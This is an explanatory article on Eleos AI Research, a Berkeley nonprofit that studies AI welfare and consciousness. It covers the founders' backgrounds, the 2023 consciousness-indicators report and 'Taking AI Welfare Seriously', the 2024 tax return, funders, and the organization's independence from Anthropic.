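# Eleos AI Research: founding, people, funding and growth, 2024 to 2026

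## What Eleos studies, and what its founders did before 2024

Eleos AI Research is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally and advises AI companies on what to do about that possibility. Robert Long, Kathleen Finlinson and Kyle Fish founded it in 2024. In *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, a MATS page recruiting research fellows to work with Eleos, the organization describes its purpose as making sure people give AI systems' interests their proper weight while AI transforms society.

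This subject is called AI welfare. It concerns whether things can go well or badly for an AI system itself, and what people should do if they can. A broken thermostat is bad only for the people in the room, but a dog's broken leg is bad for the dog itself. Most people think the dog's pain gives them a reason to help, whatever the owner feels. Philosophers call the dog a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The least disputed ground for counting a being as a moral patient is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience is a little narrower than consciousness, which in this literature means only that there is something it is like to be the creature or system. Intelligence is separate from both. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) gives the example of fish, which might well be conscious although nobody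 thinks they are generally intelligent.

Some philosophers think agency, the capacity to hold goals and act on them, could make something a moral patient even if it has no experiences. In *Are AIs People?*, a 2024 interview with Long and Finlinson in the magazine Asterisk, Finlinson explained that contractualist theories of ethics treat morality as cooperation among agents who can bargain with one another, and that nothing in those theories strictly requires the agents to be conscious. Long was about evenly split on whether an agent without consciousness could be a moral patient. His overall guess, which he gave reluctantly, was a 5% chance that the leading AI systems of the time were moral patients, rising to 40% by 2030. These numbers reflect much more concern about future systems than about the chatbots of 2024.

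Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* describes two opposite mistakes people could make about AI welfare, drawing on *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report that Long and Fish helped to write. If AI systems come to matter morally and people refuse to accept it, the suffering could exceed that of factory farming. If people instead credit AI systems with interests they lack, they will give machines money and attention that humans and animals need more.

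### Robert Long

Long came to the subject through academic philosophy. He took his PhD at New York University and, while still working on it, was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Center for AI Safety's profile *Robert Long*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, in 2005 to study humanity's long-run prospects, including the dangers of advanced AI. It was one of the few places that had paid philosophers to think about digital minds. Oxford closed it in April 2024, the year Eleos began.

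In 2023 Long was a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. He studied introspection and self-report in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person who reports a headache usually has one, but a language model learns from human writing about headaches, boredom and delight, so it can produce the same sentences whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them. Long wrote a blog post on what to make of a model that says it is sentient. He, Jacqueline Harding, William D'Alessandro and Nicholas Laskowski also wrote a paper arguing that language models cannot replace human research participants. The journal AI & Society published it in June 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*.

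The fellowship was a safety programme, but AI welfare kept coming up in it. Within days of that paper, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini published an essay making a case for AI wellbeing. Long later drew on their work about "language agents", programs that give a language model written memories and plans. He thought such agents had something that looked like beliefs, but that the way those beliefs drove behaviour was too simple to be conclusive.

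Long also writes a newsletter for a general audience, Experience Machines. The Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Robert Long* lists recent essays from it on research advice for people entering the field and on open questions in "empirical AI welfare". It also introduces him as co-founder of a new organization that would evaluate AI systems for consciousness, sentience and agency. Long had already helped to build a method for such evaluations.

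### The 2023 report on AI consciousness

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, posted that large AI models might be "slightly conscious". Neither offered a test that others could apply. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) tried to supply one in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute who later joined Eleos, led the work with Long. Their seventeen co-authors included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the neuroscientist Chris Frith and the philosopher Jonathan Birch.

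The report starts from three working assumptions, which Simon and Long spell out in their summary, and does not try to explain why physical processes give rise to experience at all. The first is computational functionalism, the view that brains produce consciousness by carrying out the right kind of computation, so a machine carrying out the same computation would be conscious too. The second is that neuroscientific theories of consciousness are broadly on the right track, at least to the extent that some of the conditions they identify are necessary. The third is that researchers will learn more by looking inside a system for the functions those theories describe than by talking to it, because a conversational test may measure the wrong thing.

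The paper drew on five scientific accounts of consciousness: global workspace theory, attention schema theory, predictive processing, recurrent processing theory and higher-order theories. It also covered agency and embodiment. For each account, it listed "indicator properties", the features a system would need in order to be conscious if that account were true. There were fourteen in all, according to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). The paper combined them into one checklist instead of choosing between the theories, on the reasoning that the more indicators a system has, the more seriously one should take the possibility that it is conscious.

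How seriously to take the possibility that a system is conscious also depends on how strong the evidence for each theory is and how likely computational functionalism is to be true. Suppose someone thinks functionalism has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is true, one particular theory has a 50% chance of being correct. If a system fully meets that theory's conditions for consciousness, this person should put the chance that it is conscious at 25% or more, since other theories might add to it. People mostly disagree about these starting probabilities, which the checklist cannot determine.

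Global workspace theory is the clearest example of how a theory becomes a set of indicators. It starts from the fact that minds do a great deal unconsciously. A listener applies the rules of grammar to every sentence without noticing. According to the theory, many specialized systems in the brain work side by side in this way, and a central workspace picks out some of their information and broadcasts it to all the rest. What a person is conscious of is whatever the workspace is broadcasting. Long walked Asterisk's editors through the step from this picture to conditions that an engineer could check:

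- The system needs several specialized parts, or modules, that can operate in parallel.
- It needs a workspace of limited capacity. Because the workspace cannot hold everything, there must be a form of attention that selects what gets in.
- The workspace must send its contents back out to the modules, so that information circulates and the system uses it again.

The list does not specify what the modules have to do. People who cannot see or hear are conscious, so neither a vision module nor a hearing module can be a requirement.

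The paper then applied the checklist to real systems, including an agent trained in simulated worlds, a model that controls robots and a "virtual rodent". Language models like OpenAI's GPT series process text through a stack of layers, and each layer reads from and adds to a shared channel called the residual stream, which looks a bit like a workspace. If each module sits in a particular layer, the model fails the broadcast condition, because what a late layer writes never gets back to an earlier one. If the modules are spread across many layers, they can't be separated from the channel, so the model fails the condition about distinct modules. On either reading, the model also lacks the looping processing that recurrent processing theory requires. The Perceiver, a design from Google DeepMind, came closer but still failed the broadcast condition.

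The authors found that no system they examined had every indicator. Their second finding, that there were "no obvious technical barriers" to building systems that did, received more attention. Many of the properties looked achievable with the techniques of 2023. The second finding concerns only the indicators, so someone who rejects computational functionalism can accept it and still deny that any such machine would be conscious.

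Long himself has pointed out that a toy program with five registers, one of which collects results and passes them to the others, could satisfy a loose reading of the report's workspace conditions. He does not believe such a program would be conscious, so he thinks the conditions need tighter wording. But tightening them carries a risk, because a company with a troubling model could always find one more way the model differs from a brain. He proposed that researchers settle on their criteria in advance. The problem was already practical in 2024, when he told Asterisk that another research team had described a system meeting all of the conditions.

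The report's conclusions about particular systems date from 2023, and its method has since changed. The report assumed computational functionalism, and when Simon and Long published their summary, the philosopher Marcus Arvan replied that consciousness might depend on analog computation, which ordinary digital chips do not perform. Butlin, Long and eighteen colleagues, now including the philosopher David Chalmers, revised the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences. They treat the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower a person's confidence that a system is conscious, and they allow for indicators drawn from theories that nobody has yet proposed. The article also sets out the method more formally and argues that it can extend beyond computational functionalism, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes.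 The 2026 paper builds on the indicator approach but finds it incomplete. It offers an explanation of why different theories pick out such different indicators, and it makes room for views on which the brain's physical material matters, which Butlin and colleagues had set aside.

### Kathleen Finlinson and Kyle Fish

Neither of Long's co-founders was a philosopher of mind by profession. Finlinson studied mathematics and piano at Brigham Young University, then began a doctorate in applied mathematics at the University of Colorado, Boulder. In September 2018 she joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organization, as a research analyst (Levine 2019, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*). On her own page, *Kathleen Finlinson*, she lists a master's degree from Boulder and says that her interest in AI risk led her to Open Philanthropy.

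In one of her first projects there, she studied how far improvements in computing hardware had driven progress in AI over the preceding decades. She had to assemble historical hardware prices, which was far harder than anyone had expected. Then she had to compare them with the "level of intelligence" of successive AI systems, which she admitted was partly speculative. In her next projects, she tried to base those estimates on stronger empirical evidence. Eleos's later work closely resembles this, because it also involves estimating something that has no agreed unit, and somebody has to make a decision despite that.

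The Foresight Institute's profile of Kathleen Finlinson describes her as a forecaster of AI capabilities whose work was meant to help alignment researchers and policymakers plan. It also mentions her work as an executive coach to founders and leaders of organizations in AI policy, animal rights law and food technology. In remarks to Asterisk, she argued that since nobody could say which theory of AI welfare was right, people should look for measures that would require few resources and would help if one of the theories turned out to be true.

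Fish worked in biotechnology, first on cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, at Tufts University and the company Mission Barns. As he grew more worried about pandemics, he started a doctorate in biomedical engineering at Tufts, then left it to found Telis Bioscience with Grigory Khimulya. Telis used deep learning to design antibodies against new pathogens. Fish was its chief technology officer, and his work included setting up the laboratory, building its robots, writing its software and hiring its staff.

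His next company, Alvea, began as an emergency project during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and launched publicly in February 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on Alvea (2022). It aimed to develop a DNA vaccine that could be stored at room temperature, which would make it easier to distribute in poorer countries. In his retrospective *Alvea's story, wins and challenges* (2023), Fish reports that the company took its candidate into a Phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people, in under six months. He calls this the fastest that any startup had gone from launch to a human trial. In the comments, however, a former colleague pointed out that Alvea had adapted an existing vaccine platform and had applied to South Africa's regulator instead of the American or European one. Another reader noted that Pfizer and Moderna, which were already established, had started human trials only about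 two months after receiving the virus's genetic sequence.

Early results showed that the vaccine did not work well enough, new variants were arriving faster than the company could keep up with, and a second, more ambitious vaccine was not ready for trials. Funding for such ventures then became scarce. Alvea had grown to about 35 people within months, then went through two rounds of layoffs. Fish and the other executives closed it in 2023 and returned the remaining funds to investors.

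Eleos was at least the third organization that Fish had co-founded, according to MATS's *Kyle Fish*. The earlier two did not work on machine minds, but they gave him experience of starting something quickly in a field with few precedents. At Alvea, the founders made rushed and unusual choices about corporate governance and the division of shares, which took up the executives' time for the rest of the company's life and made it harder to raise money. Fish concluded that standard legal structures would probably have prevented most of these problems.

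## How Eleos was set up in 2024

Eleos grew out of a project that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had asked for. In 2023 Long had just moved to San Francisco for his fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. That year he published the consciousness report with Butlin and wrote a paper on AI self-reports with Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The philosopher Jeff Sebo was starting the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University (NYU). Towards the end of the year, Anthropic asked Long and Sebo to study what it should think and do about AI welfare. Long gave this account about two years later, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

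The study became the report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and also led to the founding of Eleos. Several people, notably Fish, told Long that he should scale the work up. Long agreed, and Fish joined him as a co-founder and did much of the work of getting Eleos running. Fish had only recently come to the subject from work on vaccines. Long recalls that Fish started writing to people in the field, and that the literature was small enough for a determined newcomer to read most of it quickly.

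Before returning to AI forecasting and strategy, Finlinson spent a long period in a Zen monastery. Long was not sure how her time there had prepared her for Eleos, but he credited her with helping to launch it and said she "carried the org over the finish line."

Long did not say which month they decided to start an organization, but it must have been between the Anthropic request in late 2023 and July 2024, when the new charity received its tax exemption.

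### Why they started a nonprofit

Long told 80,000 Hours that there might not be time to settle the philosophy and neuroscience of consciousness before AI transformed society, so somebody had to pick out the questions whose answers would change what people did. He wanted to see more of that work, and he wanted Eleos to be the organization that kept asking, "OK, but what are we actually going to do about it?" He did not describe choosing between a nonprofit, a university post and a company job.

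He divides the field into four questions: what would make an AI system matter morally, how to tell whether a system has that feature, what people should do about it, and where AI development is heading. Eleos works on the most applied parts of the second and third, and leaves most of the fundamental philosophy and long-range strategy to others. Philosophers could work on any of the four in a university department, but academic careers depend mainly on published papers, and a welfare test or a policy for an AI company may never lead to a paper.

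Long also gave career advice in the same interview that is relevant here, although he did not offer it as a reason for founding Eleos. He said that graduate students get very good at one kind of output and then assume they can't produce any other, and that this had happened to him. He had also found independent research a bad fit, and an organization would give him colleagues as well as a budget. He kept a note on the whiteboard by his desk telling himself not to write alone, and he said there was "no way" he would have been a solo founder.

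Long's other remarks suggest a reason not to do the work inside an AI company. He told Rodriguez that people are bad at caring about unfamiliar minds, and worse when they can make money by not caring. A company that sells access to a model has that incentive, which an outside charity mostly lacks. But the founders can't have thought company jobs were a mistake in general, because Fish took one within months.

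### Who the founders are

Sources differ on who founded Eleos. Rodriguez introduced Long as "the founder", and the episode's written summary also names only him. She was well placed to know, because she is a close friend of Long's and sits on the Eleos board, as she told listeners at the start. But she was introducing a guest, and her wording doesn't rule out other founders. Later in the conversation, Long called Fish a co-founder and said Fish and Finlinson were the two people he couldn't have done it without.

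The evidence that Fish co-founded Eleos is strong. Transformer reported in October 2024 that he had co-founded it earlier that year, and his MATS biography says the same. In an April 2025 post, *Anthropic's model welfare announcement*, Long described Fish as a friend and colleague who had worked with him to launch the organization.

Finlinson is also described as a co-founder, though Long did not use that title for her in the interview. After describing Fish's departure for Anthropic, he said that she "really helped us launch and get things running," so her largest contribution may have come a little later than Fish's. Helping with the launch can reasonably count as founding, since the organization was not public until the autumn. An early Roots of Progress Institute profile of Long already calls him a co-founder of the new organization, without naming it.

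Taken together, the sources support counting three people as founders, though their roles were unequal. Long started Eleos and has led it since, Fish helped persuade him to start it and then helped build it, and Finlinson got it through the launch. It is fair to call Long "the founder" in the sense that he began it, but Long himself also counts Fish and Finlinson as founders.

### The tax ruling and the earlier name

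The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognized the organization as a 501(c)(3) charity, which lets donors deduct their gifts. Holdings' *Eleos Ai Research Inc*, a page in an online directory of nonprofits, dates the ruling to July 2024. An organization must legally exist before it can apply, so the founders must have incorporated by then. They could have done so some months earlier, because the IRS takes time to process applications and can backdate an exemption to the day an organization was formed.

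Eleos's first legal name seems to have been Frontier Ethics Research Institute. That name still appears in the web address of the charity's page on the donation site Every.org, and in policies quoted in its Form 990, the yearly return that US charities make public. The Every.org page is headed *Eleos AI Research Inc* and lists the same taxpayer number as the Holdings page. A separate organization would have its own number, so this looks like one charity that changed its name.

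Neither page gives a date or reason for the change. The new name was in public use by October 2024, when Transformer called the organization Eleos AI, but the legal name may have changed at a different time. The AI industry uses "frontier" to describe the most advanced models, and the old name could have suited a group working on almost any ethical question about them. *Eleos*, an ancient Greek word for pity or mercy, fits an organization concerned with possible suffering, but Long did not explain the choice when he told the founding story.

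### Fish's move to Anthropic

In mid-September 2024, about two months after the tax ruling, Fish joined Anthropic. He was its first full-time employee working on the welfare of AI systems, according to Transformer, which broke the news the following month. He worked on Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. His job was to investigate what the company calls "model welfare" and work out what Anthropic and other companies should do about it.

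Fish told Transformer that Anthropic had no organizational view on AI welfare and that it was unclear what the company should be doing. He was most interested in experiments, such as tests for features of a model that might be relevant to its welfare, and he thought there were easy gains everywhere because so little work had been done.

He was the only person at Anthropic working on this full time, but others there had shown an interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had said in 2023 that AI consciousness might soon become an issue. One of the company's alignment leads had written that AI companies needed to lay the groundwork for commitments on AI welfare and to take easy measures that seemed clearly good. Google DeepMind had recently advertised for a research scientist to work on questions including machine consciousness. This suggests that Anthropic was not the only company thinking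 about the subject, though an advertisement is weak evidence of what a company will do.

Eleos therefore lost one of its three founders before most people had heard of it, but it then had a former colleague at one of the few companies that could act on its advice.

### *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*

Long describes *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* as Eleos's public debut. Eleos and Sebo's center at NYU released the report in October 2024, on the same day that Transformer reported that Anthropic had hired Fish, and a copy went onto a preprint server in November. Long and Sebo led the ten authors. The other eight were Butlin, Finlinson, Fish, Jacqueline Harding, Jacob Pfau, Toni Sims, Jonathan Birch and David Chalmers. All three of Eleos's founders were among the authors. Fish did his part before he joined Anthropic, and a note in the report records the move. Anthropic had helped fund the early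 research.

Long and Sebo had already worked together on the subject, in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (listed in Fogel, *What Do We Owe AI?*, 2025). The new report had less philosophical aims. Long told 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors wrote it mainly for AI companies and policymakers, to persuade them that serious people were allowed to work on the subject and needed to begin.

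"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" centrally claims that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. Either feature might make a system a moral patient, and the paper gives a two-part argument for each.

The first route is consciousness. Its moral premise is that a conscious being matters for its own sake. Its factual premise is that certain kinds of computation, such as the global workspace described in the 2023 report, are enough for consciousness and that some AI systems will soon perform them. Critics can dispute either premise, but most of the disagreement is about the factual one.

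The second route is robust agency. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* quotes a definition of it as the "ability to pursue goals via some particular set of cognitive states and ..." A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it keeps a room at a set temperature without any beliefs about the room or desire for warmth. A system that forms plans based on something like beliefs and desires might qualify. The factual premise is easier to accept on this route, because AI companies are spending heavily to build agents that plan and act, and could produce the relevant features without aiming for them. The moral premise is harder to accept, and Long was undecided about it.

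The second route matters most to people who think consciousness depends on biology. Sebo told Transformer that he took seriously the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that consciousness needs an architecture that works more like living tissue than silicon chips. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the first route is closed to ordinary computers, but the second may still be open. Long has since gone further, telling Rodriguez that if he met a being like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and found that its internal computations resembled a brain's, he would care about it even if it turned out not to be conscious.

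Sebo replied to Godfrey-Smith that such views might well be correct, but that nobody would know for a long time and companies had to make decisions in the meantime. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* makes a similar argument against dismissing the whole question, which requires being very confident about several of the hardest problems in philosophy and science at once. Someone who gives each of the two routes only a one-in-ten chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that at least one succeeds at 19%.

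Transformer cited surveys of experts alongside the argument. In one, 67% of responding members of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness said that machines definitely or probably could be conscious. In a survey of philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems would be conscious, slightly more than the 35% who thought the same of flies. These figures make it hard to call the idea fringe. They are much weaker support for the claim about the "near future," because someone can believe that a machine could eventually be conscious without expecting it to happen within a century.

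"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" recommends that AI companies take three steps. The first is to acknowledge that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue, and to make sure their language models do too. A chatbot trained to flatly deny that it could ever be conscious would not meet this recommendation, and neither would one that insisted it was conscious.

The second step is to assess AI systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency. Sebo hoped to adapt the "marker" method that researchers use for animals. They list features associated with conscious experience in humans, such as tending a wound, and look for them in a crab or a bee. No single marker is conclusive, but several together can raise the probability that the animal is conscious. With a language model, researchers also have to look at what happens inside the system, as the 2023 report did.

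The third step is to prepare policies for treating AI systems with an appropriate level of moral concern, before anyone knows whether the systems need it. "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" also recommends that each company appoint an "AI welfare officer" responsible for these steps. Anthropic had hired Fish to research the question some weeks before the recommendation appeared, though not under that title.

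None of these steps requires a company to believe that its models are conscious or to change how it uses them. This makes the recommendations easy to accept, but it also means that a company could follow all three without deciding what it would do if an assessment produced worrying results. Sebo thought that governments might eventually have to be involved and should start preparing early, because he did not expect a secure theory of consciousness before the decisions had to be made.

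## Governance, funding and independence from AI companies

Eleos advises companies that have a financial stake in its advice, so it matters who funds and oversees it. Little public information is available on either, and most of it comes from a single tax return, for 2024, and a few funders' pages that mention Eleos.

### What charity status requires

As a 501(c)(3) organization, Eleos generally pays no income tax on its donations. In exchange, it must work for a purpose that tax law allows, such as charity, education or science. Nobody may take its surplus as profit. It can't back candidates for office, and it can lobby only to a limited extent.

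These rules would allow Eleos to take money from an AI company. Anthropic, for example, could donate to it or pay it for advice, as long as the work served the charity's purpose and insiders didn't personally profit.

Eleos's yearly Form 990 covers its income, spending, officers and some questions about governance. The IRS receives the names of large donors on a separate schedule, but the public does not. In the copy of the 2024 return on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit filings, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces the donors' names, addresses and amounts. A charity like Eleos generally has to complete this schedule if any one donor gives $5,000 or more, so at least one donor gave that much. The total number of donors is unknown. Donors that are US charities can sometimes be identified from their own returns, where they have to list their larger grants. Companies and individuals do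 not have to disclose their gifts in this way.

### The 2024 return

This was Eleos's first return. An outside accountant prepared it, and Long signed it on November 13, 2025. The main figures are:

| Item | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $762,000 |
| Other income | $250 |
| Total revenue | $762,250 |
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $251,897 |
| Other spending | $48,098 |
| Total spending | $299,995 |
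| Net assets at year-end | $462,255 |

Pay and benefits made up 84% of spending. The largest other items were $19,943 in management fees, $11,023 for a coworking space and $6,709 for travel. Eleos ended 2024 with about one and a half times what it had spent that year. The organization was new and probably did most of its spending after the tax ruling in July, and at that pace the money would have lasted about nine months. These figures are a poor guide to Eleos in 2026, when the top of the salary range in its *Research Scientist* advertisement, $428,982, exceeded its total spending in 2024.

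The return contains some evident mistakes. It lists zero employees, yet Eleos paid $224,897 in wages and $18,255 in payroll taxes, about the ratio expected for ordinary staff. The zero may appear because an outside payroll firm filed the wage forms under its own employer identification number. The return also lists zero voting board members, although it names three directors. One schedule counts the $762,000 twice, first as gifts and then as receipts from activities such as admissions, for a total of $1,524,000.

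The main financial totals look safe to use. Revenue minus spending exactly equals year-end net assets, as does the $462,636 in cash minus a $381 credit card balance. But nobody audited the accounts, and the division of spending into categories is less reliable than the totals. Eleos reported no fundraising spending on its return for a year when it raised $762,000, though someone must have spent time raising that money.

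Eleos reported 100% public support on the schedule with the double counting, but that figure doesn't show that it has many donors. The calculation leaves out gifts from certain insiders and large donors, and Eleos entered zero for these. The IRS also gives new charities five years before they have to pass the public support test. Impala, a company that sells data on nonprofits, states on its *Eleos AI Research Inc* page that no single funder provides half of Eleos's revenue. However, Impala labels that summary as written by ChatGPT and gives no donor figures to support it. One foundation could still have supplied nearly all of the 2024 money.

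Siviq's data end in 2024. Eleos's 2025 return was due in May 2026, or in November with an extension. The IRS often takes months to publish a return after receiving it. Anyone can ask a charity directly for a copy of its return, and Eleos indicated on its 2024 form that it provides its documents on request.

### Officers and board

The return lists Fish as president, Long as vice president and Luisa Rodriguez as a board member, with average weekly hours of ten, five and two respectively. It shows no pay from Eleos to any of them and does not list Finlinson.

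A Form 990 has to list everyone who held office at any point in the year, and Fish didn't leave for Anthropic until September, so his title on the form does not show that he was running Eleos while he worked at Anthropic. Long was president by November 2025, when he signed the return under that title. The date he became president isn't public.

The entry for Long, which lists five hours a week and no pay, is harder to make sense of. Five hours seems very little for the lead author of the report that introduced Eleos. Either he was paid some of the wages and the entry is wrong about his pay, or all $224,897 went to people not named in the return. There would have to be at least three of them, since the form also shows nobody earning more than $100,000. Because the return contains other errors, it is weak evidence that Long worked for free.

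Rodriguez was still on the board when she interviewed Long for 80,000 Hours in November 2025. She described her seat and their friendship as a conflict of interest, but said she was fairly confident she would have invited him anyway. She was right to tell the audience. The friendship may also make her board role harder, because a charity's board has to supervise its chief executive and, if necessary, replace them. The IRS would not count friendship against a board member's independence, because its definition is based mainly on pay and business dealings.

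In 2024, the people overseeing Eleos were two of its founders and a friend of one of them. Small charities often begin this way, but it meant that Eleos had little outside scrutiny while its ties to Anthropic were forming.

### Who funds Eleos

The closest thing to a named grant is a listing by Granted AI, a search service for grant seekers, which names Macroscopic Ventures as a past funder of Eleos. Macroscopic is a nonprofit that works on AI misuse, conflict and AI welfare, and it gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum. A grant to Eleos would fit its interests, and the listing is probably right, but it is second-hand and gives no amount or date.

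Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, has mentioned Eleos at least twice. Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund* reproduces Longview's description of a fund for research and public education on whether AI systems could be sentient. Under the heading of outreach to AI labs, Longview wrote that it aimed to support "non-profits such as Eleos AI" in developing model assessments and guidance for developers. This statement of intent makes a grant likely at some point, but it doesn't show that Longview made one.

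The fund grew out of the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview formed in 2025 with Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes the Consortium's call for applications as the first large-scale one on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. The three funders offered fellowships to researchers and invited applications for practical projects. Longview's *Request for Proposals* for practical projects was open to new organizations and to new programmes at existing ones, so Eleos could have applied. When the round closed, Longview still had about $2.5 million worth of vetted projects that it wanted to see funded. Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* notes that The Navigation Fund has since handed its part of the work to the Astera Institute.

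The $762,000 that Eleos raised in 2024 could not have come from the Consortium, which did not exist yet. Its members could have given separately before it formed.

In 2026 Longview Philanthropy invited another round of applications, which closed on July 24. In its *Request for Proposals* for that round, Longview named Eleos and the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy as examples of new organizations in the field and asked for more like them. This is not proof that Eleos received money. Longview expected typical grants for applied work to start between $50,000 and $2 million. The upper figure is more than two and a half times Eleos's income in 2024.

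Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Finlinson once worked, is a less certain source of funding. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that Good Ventures, the foundation whose giving it advises, "appears now open" to funding work on digital minds. There is no confirmed grant to Eleos from Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor to AI safety.

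### Money and access from Anthropic

Transformer is the main source for the claim that Anthropic helped fund the early research behind *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. The Digital Minds Newsletter also mentions the company's support for the report, but it may be repeating what was already public. Neither gives an amount or names the recipient. Anthropic's request to Long and Sebo came months before Eleos had its tax exemption, so the money could have gone to either of them or to a university. The evidence supports saying that Anthropic helped pay for the work from which Eleos grew, but not that it funded Eleos itself.

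In its 2024 return, Eleos described giving "expert advice" to leading AI companies as one of its main activities and reported no income from fees for services, so it seems to have advised them for free. Any donation from a company would be included in the $762,000 in contributions, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a foundation's grant.

Eleos may also have an indirect financial tie to Anthropic. The EA Forum lists Anthropic's Series A and Series B, two early funding rounds, among Macroscopic's past investments. If Macroscopic did fund Eleos, some of Eleos's money came from an organization that had stood to gain from Anthropic's success. This would be worth disclosing, but it is a weak reason to doubt Eleos's findings, since Macroscopic gives to AI welfare work because it worries about the harm AI companies might do.

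Access to models seems to threaten Eleos's independence more than funding does. Eleos could assess the welfare of Claude models only because Anthropic gave it access. Eleos can replace a donor who dislikes its results, but only Anthropic can provide early access to an unreleased Claude model, so Eleos has an obvious reason not to annoy it. Fish's position adds to the problem, because whenever Eleos judges how Anthropic treats its models, it is judging its own co-founder's work.

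The bias could run in either direction. An AI company might prefer to hear that its models are content, because fixing a welfare problem would cost money. It might also welcome the suggestion that its models could be conscious, because that makes them sound impressive. Such bias is hard to detect from results alone. *Eleos AI Research*, a summary of Eleos's findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, notes that they "largely corroborate" the company's own. Two honest teams studying the same model should often agree, but a team afraid of losing access would also agree with the company. Not all the findings were flattering, however. The model's statements about which tasks it preferred only weakly predicted what it did, and its responses included requests that a company might find inconvenient, such as for a way to leave some conversations.

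### The arguments about independence

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay about charities in the effective altruism movement, argues that donations from Anthropic employees could shape which groups survive, even if nobody gives orders. The donors share information, friends and a financial interest in the company, so their separate choices may favour the same sort of organization. The essay considers the objection that Anthropic's staff disagree with one another and that employees of drug companies sometimes give to those companies' critics, but its argument requires only that enough donors lean the same way. Outsiders can't tell whether this applies to Eleos without knowing who its donors are.

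*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* accepts that philosophers with ties to the AI industry have conflicts of interest but denies that these are significant, because most philosophical work on AI is critical and the profession rewards criticism. This argument defends philosophy departments better than it defends Eleos, because a professor who writes about algorithmic bias usually doesn't need a company's permission to do the research. The essay's author takes no money from the industry and holds that readers would have a right to know if that changed. By that standard, the note in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* about Fish's new job was good practice.

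Long told Rodriguez that he leans towards thinking it could be good for everyone if companies built AI systems that truly enjoyed working for people. Fish had told her much the same. Critics could point out that this conclusion is convenient for a company that sells the work of AI systems, but the argument should still be judged on its reasons. Long also set out the objections at length, including the worry that such a society would get used to servitude, and noted that Sebo would rather leave AI systems some room to develop their own aims.

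*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* comes closest to an answer from Eleos. It argues that AI welfare should not remain solely in the hands of private companies, and notes that their reasons for making AI safe, such as legal liability, may not apply to the AI's own welfare. In the short term, it expects outside experts and companies to work together case by case. Later, it calls for common standards and outside oversight by bodies comparable to safety auditors and government regulators. On this view, Eleos's cooperation with Anthropic is a stopgap until an outside body has the authority to inspect models without a company's invitation. That is a reasonable defence of working with companies, but it does not address how Eleos should protect its judgment in the meantime.

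Other nonprofits that work with AI companies have published more than Eleos about their funding and conflict-of-interest rules. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with its date and purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, sets out its rules on conflicts of interest in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Eleos is not known to have a rule on accepting company money. On its 2024 tax return, it answered "no" when asked if it had a written conflict-of-interest policy. Tax law doesn't require one. The answer may be another error, because the same return includes a rule from the organization's time as the Frontier Ethics Research Institute that promises to show its "Conflict of Interest Policy" to anyone who asks.

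## Staff, projects and growth since 2025

After Fish moved to Anthropic, Long and Finlinson were the only founders left at Eleos. The first senior colleague known to have joined them was Rosie Campbell, who had arrived by April 2025 and is now managing director. She writes in Roots of Progress' *Rosie Campbell* that she left a research engineering job in 2017 to work on the direction AI was taking. According to MATS, she was then assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and head of safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI. She later joined OpenAI, where she led the Policy Frontiers team, which looked for important but neglected policy questions.

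Campbell left OpenAI in late 2024, after almost three and a half years. Futurism reported that the exit of a close colleague, Miles Brundage, prompted her decision. Brundage had advised the company on how ready it and the world were for AI with human-level abilities, and OpenAI dissolved his team when he left. In her farewell message, Campbell told colleagues that she could pursue safe and beneficial AI more effectively from outside. Her work at OpenAI had included digital sentience, and she was sad that she could no longer see a place for such work there.

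Finlinson was head of strategy at Eleos in March 2025. No public source confirms that she has left, but she may have done so by November 2025, when Long described her contribution in the past tense and mentioned only her part in the launch.

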